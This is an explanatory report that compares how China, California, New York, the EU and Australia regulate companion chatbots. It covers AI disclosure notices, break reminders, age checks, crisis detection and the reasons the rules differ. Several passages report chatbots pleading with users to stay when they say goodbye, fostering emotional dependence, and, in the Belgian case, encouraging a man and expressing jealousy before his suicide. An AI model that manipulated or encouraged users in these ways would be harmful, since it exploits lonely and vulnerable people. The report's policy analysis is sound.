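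University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* also says that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme cases, it could prompt thoughts of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. She mentions a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

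One such message doesn't show that a reminder would have made things worse, and the commentary isn't an experiment. According to Michigan State University (2026), the commentary calls for research on how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best.

The farewell experiments provide some indirect evidence about reminders. The researchers had told participants that they would talk to an AI companion. Yet of the participants whose continued chats the researchers read, 43 percent answered its pleas politely, as if it were someone they could hurt. One reassured it, "You have been more than enough".

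Research on Replika reviewed by Fang and colleagues suggests that dependent users often see the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they must look after. A notice saying that the chatbot won't suffer if they log off might address that belief better than a label reading "AI", though this wording would need testing too.

So there is a good case for a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever a user asks. There is little reason to expect New York's repeated notices to weaken an existing bond. China's extra reminder needs particular care because providers must give it to users who seem excessively dependent, and some of these may be the lonely people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

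### Break reminders

Companies have used break reminders for years but have produced little evidence that they work on chatbots. Character.AI showed under-18s a notice after an hour, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. We can't tell from this alone whether anyone stopped chatting when they saw it.

The evidence from social media is discouraging. When TikTok tested a 60-minute prompt for teenagers, their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents reported by NPR in 2024. China's gaming limits, which logged minors out and kept them out, reduced their play much more. A chatbot reminder that users can dismiss is more like TikTok's prompt.

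The MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't support two or three hours as a threshold. No participant averaged even half an hour a day. The main analysis also fitted a straight line to the relationship between time and dependence, so it couldn't have revealed a point beyond which dependence rose more sharply.

The trial measured total time per day, but China's and California's current reminders appear only after continuous use, so a heavy user who takes breaks may never see one. California's new default limits for minors are one hour per session and two hours per day. The daily limit does cover total use, but the research doesn't support those exact figures either.

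Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reports that eSafety had heard of children as young as 10 talking to chatbots for up to six hours a day. A two-hour reminder would reach such a child if a single session lasted that long, but only after much of the day had gone.

The chatbot's reply after a break reminder probably matters as much as the reminder itself. If the user says goodbye and the companion answers with "one more thing", it can undo the reminder's effect. Rules should therefore combine break reminders with restrictions on how chatbots respond to goodbyes. China has both for users of all ages, while California's current law gives minors only the reminder.

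### Age checks near 18

A company can ask users their age, check a document, estimate age from a face or infer it from behaviour. Users don't have to show a document if their age is estimated from their face, but this method is least reliable for people close to the age limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the best software it tested on visa photos was wrong by about three years on average.

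Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of four years. That gives an average error of about 3.2 years. If the software accepts everyone it estimates to be at least $c$ years old, the probability that a person aged $a$ passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a certain value. A company can let fewer children through by raising $c$ above 18, but it then turns away more adults.

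| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 23% | 40% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 7% | 16% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 2% | 89% | 11% |

These figures are illustrative. Software that is more accurate for teenagers would do better, but the trade-off would remain. With a pass mark of 25, the check keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but almost nine in ten 20-year-olds must prove their age in another way.

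For many adults, the alternative will be to show an identity document. Doing so on a companion app is a greater privacy risk than in a wine shop, because a leak could connect someone's legal name with years of intimate conversation. The company can reduce the risk by having an outside service confirm only that the user is over 18, an approach that New York's rules on age assurance encourage.

Children can also get around an accurate check by using an adult's face, document or unlocked phone. Australia has barred under-16s from having social media accounts since 10 December 2025. eSafety (2026) found that platforms had removed or restricted many accounts, but that a substantial proportion of under-16s still kept accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks. *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (MLex, July 2026) summarised the regulator's first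 evaluation, which found that account ownership had fallen only modestly after three months and that most children who previously had accounts could still keep or create them.

eSafety blamed this largely on platforms that hadn't introduced effective checks. The results are therefore a better measure of what companies did in the first three months than of what the technology can do.

### Australia's codes for companions

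Australia's rules for chatbots are separate from its social media ban. Most of its Age-Restricted Material Codes, which industry drafted and the regulator, eSafety, registered, took effect on 9 March 2026. They cover pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the regulator's first enforcement priorities. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about $35 million).

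eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the part of the codes that applies to companion chatbots, requires companies to assess how likely children are to generate each kind of restricted material. If the risk is high, the company must check ages before giving access to the service or to that material. If the risk is moderate, it can instead prevent the chatbot from producing the material, and test whether this works. The codes don't prescribe a method of age assurance or require government identity documents. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* adds that companies must consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety aim.

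The codes regulate dangerous content rather than attachment, so an erotic role-play app would normally need age checks. A companion that told a 14-year-old every night how much it missed her might not need them, as long as it avoided sexual, violent and self-harm content.

A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance, and 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block users in Australia. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps. Three quarters of the companion products had no working or planned filter or age check, a worse result than for large assistants. Reuters relied on test prompts, published policies and company statements, so it may have missed some preparations, and some companies may have acted in the final week.

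eSafety had already questioned four companion companies about their practices between July and September 2025, before the codes applied. eSafety found that none had robust age assurance. Chub AI had even shown Australians who searched for certain blocked characters a message that included the words "Please use a VPN".

| Company | Age checks in July–September 2025 | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|
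| Character.AI | App-store rating or users' own word | Age assurance and no open-ended chat for minors, by early 2026 |
| Chai | The same; took no action on underage users it found | Chat only for paying subscribers, from 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | App-store rating or users' own word | Blocked the whole country from 1 October 2025 |
| Nomi | App-store rating or users' own word | Promised further age assurance |

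eSafety welcomed these moves. But a subscription isn't an age check, since a teenager may have a bank card or use a parent's. Blocking a country protects children only if they don't use a VPN, and it takes the companion away from adults too. Character.AI made the most relevant change, but it had announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025 amid American lawsuits, so the Australian codes can't take full credit.

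The codes also cover only part of children's emotional use of AI, because a family-friendly general assistant can satisfy the codes and still become a child's main confidant. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79 percent had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8 percent had used a companion. Among those who had used either, 22 percent had talked to it about their feelings or difficulties.

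It is too early to know how strictly eSafety will enforce the codes against companion chatbots. Two months after the codes took effect, eSafety used them to issue a direction to a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images. eSafety says in *From homework to heartache* that it is requiring providers to show how they comply.

Australia's lower house has since amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The government supported the amendment, which doesn't stop children from using chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. The final version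 presumably includes the amendment. Companies will have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm or risk fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue.

### Missed crises and false alarms

Of the four companies eSafety questioned, only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chub AI didn't look for such messages. The regulator also asked how often the companies' safety tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know, and Nomi had either stopped recording the figures or never had them. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI measured precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught), but said its methods didn't produce a single error rate.

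Precision depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Let $p$ be the share of users who are in danger on a given day, $s$ the share of those users the system catches, and $f$ the share of all other users it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

The table gives the result for a system that catches 90 percent of real cases.

| Users in danger | Precision if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 others | Precision if it wrongly flags 1 in 100 others |
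|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% |

The 8 percent in the first row matches the earlier example of an app with a million daily users, where 90 flags were correct and about 1,000 were false. Whether that many false flags is acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a crisis line to 1,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so a company can use a sensitive detector for that purpose. Calling 1,000 families every day, as China's rules could lead a company to do, is much harder to justify.

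A second check by trained staff would help. If reviewers confirmed 95 percent of the real cases and mistakenly confirmed 5 percent of the false ones, the company would make about 136 calls, 86 of them justified. It would miss 14 people in danger instead of 10, because reviewers would dismiss some real cases. Spending ten minutes on each flag would require about 23 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Character.AI reported 37 trust and safety staff in September 2025, 16 of them moderators, while Nomi had seven employees in total and nobody who worked only on safety.

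Missed cases are harder to count because nothing draws attention to them. In the same example, the detector misses ten people among the almost one million it didn't flag. An auditor reading randomly chosen users' chats would have to check about 100,000 users to find one missed case. Testers can instead write messages from imaginary users in danger and see how many the system catches, but real people are often less explicit, and some are only playing a character.

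## Why Chinese and Western rules differ, and where they now agree

China and the American states now have similar rules on what a companion chatbot may do with a teenager, but still differ on what it may do with an adult. The EU has no specific rules for either. The table gives the main rules in each place as of December 2026, with start dates for those not yet in force.

| Subject | China | California | New York | EU |
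|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment features | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; no inducing dependence or delaying exit at any age | For minors from July 2027: no simulated romance, claims of feelings or encouragement to rely on the chatbot | For minors from January 2027: twelve categories banned, including personal relationships and flattery | Ban on manipulation, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
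| Time | Break reminder every two hours; time settings for minors | Three-hour break reminder for known minors; from July 2027, one hour per session and two per day by default | AI reminder every three hours; no time limit | None |
| Age | "Effective measures" to identify minors | Age signals from devices and app stores from 2027 | Age assurance from January 2027 before a user gets the banned features | No general check; data protection authorities can order one |
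| Crisis response | Help the user and tell a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to a crisis service; further duties towards minors from July 2027 | Refer to a crisis service | No specific duty |
| Data | Separate consent to train on sensitive information | General privacy law; limits on using children's data from July 2027 | General law; from January 2027, no use of minors' personal details from earlier sessions | Legal basis for every use, including training |
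| Enforcer | CAC and other regulators, with a safety assessment at launch | Injured users; public prosecutors too under the 2026 law | Attorney general | Data protection, AI and consumer authorities |
| Largest penalty | 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation; under the 2026 law, $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $15,000 a day (2025 law); $25,000 per violation (2026 law) | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for banned manipulation |

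California's coming limits on children's data resemble China's rule on training. Under the text of SB 1119 posted on GovBuddy, an operator may not sell a child's personal information and may use it only to provide or maintain the service, keep users safe or meet legal obligations. Unlike China's rule, which lets a company train on sensitive chats if the user agrees, SB 1119 has no exception for consent. A Californian company could still argue that training is part of maintaining the service.

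### One evening in four cities

Suppose a 16-year-old girl opens a companion app that admits teenagers one evening in January 2027. She asks it to be her boyfriend and talks to it from 7 pm to midnight. In the last hour, she writes that she is going to kill herself.

In Shanghai, a companion app must ask a 16-year-old girl for her age and for a guardian or emergency contact. At that age she doesn't need her parents' consent. If she claims to be 19, her protection depends on whether the company notices. In New York, the same lie wouldn't unlock the banned features, because the app must withhold them until it has checked her age by an approved method. In Los Angeles, the app probably has to establish her age too, since SB 1119's section on age checks has no delayed start date. In Milan, the company needs a legal basis for using her data, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that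 a contract can't be that basis for minors.

If a 16-year-old girl asks a companion app to be her boyfriend, an app in Shanghai must refuse, even if her parents approve. An app in New York must also refuse, and may not imply any personal relationship with her. In Los Angeles, the app may play her boyfriend even if her age is known, because California's ban on simulated romance with minors does not start until July. In Milan, no rule forbids the role itself, and the manipulation ban would apply only if the app used manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm.

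If she talks without a pause, the Shanghai app must remind her of the time at 9 and 11 pm. It must also offer time limits for minors, but the 2026 Measures don't specify their length. New York's 2025 law requires the app to remind her that it is an AI at the start and again at 10 pm. In Milan, the app must make clear at the start that it is an AI, unless this is obvious.

In Los Angeles, the app may not have to interrupt her at all that month, because SB 1119 seems to end the three-hour break reminder on 1 January, six months before the new limits begin. According to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026), a separate bill amending the same section was still before the Assembly in July 2026. It might have closed this gap if it became law. From July 2027, her first session would have to end at 8 pm, and she could have only one more hour that day. To talk for five hours, she would need chatbots from three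 operators, unless a parent changed the settings.

If a user writes that she is going to kill herself, the Shanghai company must help her and promptly tell her guardian or emergency contact. The apps in New York and Los Angeles must refer her to a crisis service but don't have to call her parents. From July, a Californian operator that finds the threat credible and imminent must either warn a parent with a linked account or give the user a direct way to reach a helpline. If it warns a parent, it must tell the user and keep the record of the conversation for at least three years. EU law has no specific crisis duty for companion chatbots.

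New York's 2026 law may leave minors without the protections of its 2025 law. The 2025 law requires the reminders and the crisis referral, but it covers only chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. The 2026 law, in the New York State Senate's text, bans the first two of these features for minors, at least where personal matters are concerned. A company could therefore argue that its version for teenagers is no longer an "AI companion" under the older law and needs neither reminders nor a crisis protocol. The attorney general could reply that teenagers are using the same system as adults.

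In China, a companion app must let users leave when they say goodbye. New York bans emotional appeals to keep users from leaving, and from July California will forbid apps to discourage breaks. In Italy, a single plea to stay is unlikely to cause enough harm to be illegal.

If she were 26, little would change in Milan. The American apps could play her boyfriend for as long as she liked, though in New York she would first have to prove her age. They would still have to refer her to a crisis service. The Shanghai app could also play her boyfriend, but it would have to remind her to take breaks, respond if she seemed dependent and call her emergency contact in a crisis.

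### Two theories of the difference

Xin, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, attributes the difference to what each country assumes about users. In Xin's account, American regulators treat a chatbot as a neutral tool and assume that users can decide rationally how close to get to it and accept the consequences. The state protects that choice by making sure users know the chatbot is a machine, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators, Xin argues, see users as members of families and communities who can be vulnerable to a chatbot. They therefore expect companies to build social values into the design and to protect users' relationships with other people.

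China's requirement to call an emergency contact is good evidence for this theory, because it makes the family part of the response even when the user is an adult. The ban on inducing dependence that damages real relationships also fits the theory.

But Xin compared China's 2025 draft with the laws that New York and California passed in 2025, and all three have since changed their rules. China removed two provisions that dealt directly with family relationships: the ban on imitating older users' relatives and the parents' right to have a child's chats deleted. Xin acknowledges both removals in footnotes. New York now bans certain features for minors regardless of what the child or the parents want, which is hard to describe as a defence of individual choice.

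The theory works better if it is limited to adults. Legal systems that give adults wide freedom have long restricted what children may do, so New York can ban a virtual boyfriend for a 16-year-old and allow one for a 26-year-old without contradiction. But the early versions of SB 243 would have restricted features that increased engagement for adults too, so some California legislators were evidently willing to limit adults' choices.

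In a July 2026 report on the American laws, Xin and colleagues described New York's 2025 law as relying on informed users and a public enforcer, and California's as paying more attention to vulnerable users. By then New York's legislature had already passed its much stricter bill on minors. The state's basic view of users probably hadn't changed that much in little more than a year, so other causes must have mattered.

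Xin and colleagues also recommend "protective friction", deliberately making a product a little harder to keep using, instead of relying on a single notice. California's one-hour sessions add this kind of friction, and Governor Newsom signed them into law two months after the report.

Singer and Sheehan, of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focus on enforcement. They contrast China's detailed requirements and central oversight with California's reliance on lawsuits. California's 2025 law gave companies some freedom in how they reduced the risk of self-harm but left them liable for damages if they broke the law and someone was hurt.

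This contrast has also weakened since they wrote in February 2026. California's SB 1119 sets time limits and lists behaviour that companies must try to prevent, while the Chinese rules leave time limits and methods of age assurance largely to companies, at least until the technical standard is ready. On these points, California's law is now more prescriptive for minors. New York also fits the liability model poorly, because only its attorney general can enforce its companion laws.

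The rules still differ in timing. A Chinese provider must file its safety assessment at launch, whereas a Californian operator won't have to file its assessment with a regulator. Large Californian operators must send the attorney general a summary of each audit, but the first audits aren't due until 2029.

Europe fits neither theory. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika by administrative order, as a Chinese regulator might have done, but it acted to protect people's rights over their data and didn't involve users' families or restrict romance. A simpler explanation is that European authorities have mostly applied general data and AI laws, which legislators didn't write with companion chatbots in mind.

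### Other explanations

Political control of content explains part of China's enforcement system. The CAC already required security assessments for AI services that could influence public opinion, so it could add questions about emotional dependence to those assessments. However, censorship does not obviously explain why the government would require break reminders or stop chatbots from prolonging a goodbye. Singer and Sheehan describe the new rules as a move beyond China's early focus on content to wider social risks.

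Free-speech law better explains the lack of limits on chatbots for American adults. Xin cites two cases that make it harder for legislators to interfere with how a product works. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held that computer source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew that opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that social media platforms can have a right to choose which posts to show.

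The state laws are consistent with this explanation, since they require notices and crisis referrals for everyone but restrict features only for minors. But the First Amendment didn't stop New York's legislators from banning chatbots from expressing personal opinions to minors, although it may still stop courts from enforcing that ban. European legislators aren't bound by the First Amendment, and they haven't adopted specific limits on adults' attachment either. Free-speech law can therefore explain American legislators' caution, but governments might have other reasons not to set such limits for adults.

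Companies influenced the rules in the United States and probably in China too. In California, they helped remove audits from SB 243. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) still said the bill addressed "emotional manipulation risks", although the bill no longer contained the clause on increasing engagement. Xin reports that an earlier version of New York's 2025 law let private individuals sue, but legislators left enforcement to the attorney general after objections about excessive litigation. In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce praised SB 1119 for keeping the issue in the Legislature, where it said all stakeholders could have "a seat at the table", instead of leaving it to a ballot measure.

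In China, the CAC dropped the human takeover requirement and narrowed the consent rule for training. As drafted, both would have been expensive for companies. Dong and Wang note that the final text also added the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. The CAC may have been responding to companies' objections or to the government's own plans for the AI industry. Singer and Sheehan had observed that China had been simplifying compliance for three years to protect its competitiveness. Commercial interests help to explain why both countries weakened their proposals, but not why China kept its rules on adults' dependence.

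Publicity after deaths explains much of the timing of US rules. When she signed New York's law, Governor Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). She also had an electoral motive. Bloomberg Government reported in June that controlling large technology companies was a key part of her campaign for re-election that November.

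California named its law after Adam Raine. According to Xin and colleagues' summary of his parents' lawsuit, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats as self-harm content, but the company never effectively intervened. OpenAI replied that he had bypassed its safeguards and had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case was still in its pre-trial stages in July 2026. The allegation that OpenAI detected danger and did little about it is a plausible reason for SB 1119's crisis duties and audits.

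A widely reported death doesn't always lead to a companion law. In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of frequent conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Xin writes that the chatbot had encouraged him and expressed jealousy about his marriage. The EU adopted the AI Act the next year without any rules specific to companion chatbots. His age may have mattered, since parents of teenagers led the American campaigns. China adopted rules for all ages without a case as prominent as the American ones.

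There is only weak evidence that China's low marriage and birth rates are another reason for its rules, though people with virtual partners may be less interested in finding real ones. The ban on designing chatbots to replace social contact fits this theory, but the Measures allow virtual partners for adults and ban them for minors, who are too young to marry. The official explanation of the draft emphasised dignity, dependence, life and health. Dong and Wang discuss the aims of the rules at length without mentioning marriage or births.

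App-store rules explain some similarities between products, such as filters on sexual content in places where erotic chat with a chatbot is legal, but not why only China requires companies to contact an adult user's family. China and California have also given app stores a role in enforcing government rules.

### What regulators learned from each other

Singer and Sheehan write that China's AI policy community "closely follows U.S. regulation" and often adapts useful parts of it. They suggest that the similarities between China's draft and California's SB 243 may not be a coincidence. The CAC published its draft about two and a half months after California's governor signed SB 243, so influence is possible. But China already had anti-addiction rules for games, so its officials could have thought of a break reminder independently.

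The evidence is clearer among Chinese scholars. Dong and Wang study the exemptions in both states' laws before proposing changes to the Chinese Measures. The exemption they propose for video-game characters closely follows California's, and they cite the EU's AI Act in support of protecting vulnerable adults. But they reject strict limits on all emotional AI, which they see as too close to the EU's caution about emotion recognition.

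The word "ongoing" in China's final definition of a companion service may be another example, since the American definitions already included a sustained relationship. But the CAC may have added the word in response to critics who thought the draft was too broad.

Xin and colleagues' July report, prepared for a forum at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, draws lessons for China from the American lawsuits and laws, including that it is a mistake to rely too much on users' rational judgement. Chinese state media also follow the subject. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) covered Hochul's signature the next day, along with California's new law. However, an English-language news report is weak evidence of what Chinese officials will copy.

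The American states are less likely to have copied China. California's two-hour daily limit matches the one that China's 2023 draft on minor mode proposed for 16- and 17-year-olds. But Character.AI had also used a two-hour limit in 2025, and California already had a law on addictive social media feeds. New York also had an earlier law against addictive feeds for minors, and according to LaCasse, Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on it.

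### Where the rules agree

All four jurisdictions require companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to AI. China, California and New York also agree that a chatbot shouldn't be a minor's romantic partner, although California's rule hasn't taken effect yet. All three require companies to respond when users talk about suicide, but only the American laws specifically require a referral to a crisis service. China and California have also adopted rules on children's spending.

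A company could offer much the same product to teenagers in China, California and New York if it removed romance, personal memory and claims of feelings, added regular reminders and parental controls, and limited sessions to an hour. The Chinese version would also need political filters, a safety assessment and a way to contact the family. Companies may prefer to build one restricted version for teenagers instead of adjusting their product for every American state.

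### Where they still differ

The same approach wouldn't work for adults, because only China has a specific rule against making them dependent on chatbots. That rule may be hard to enforce, but it gives officials a reason to ask how a company keeps its adult users talking.

The duty to contact someone close to an adult user is also specific to China. Xin's theory explains this difference better than lobbying or free speech does, because the question is whether to involve a suicidal adult's family without the adult's agreement.

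None of the other three jurisdictions has copied China's filing requirement. An American state that made chatbots wait for official approval could face a constitutional challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone can speak. Free-speech law may therefore explain why the states have avoided a Chinese-style approval system, but a simple duty to file a report would be easier to defend.

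Of the four, only California has companion laws that let injured users sue. In China and New York, people may still have claims under general law, and Europeans can seek compensation for violations of data protection law. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability might work best for continuing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. Emotional dependence is mostly a continuing harm to individuals, which would favour California's approach. But Xin points out that American victims often have to prove deception or a fundamental design defect. An adult who has lost contact with friends over several years may find it very hard to prove that the chatbot caused it, so a rule on how the chatbot behaves could help where a lawsuit would fail.
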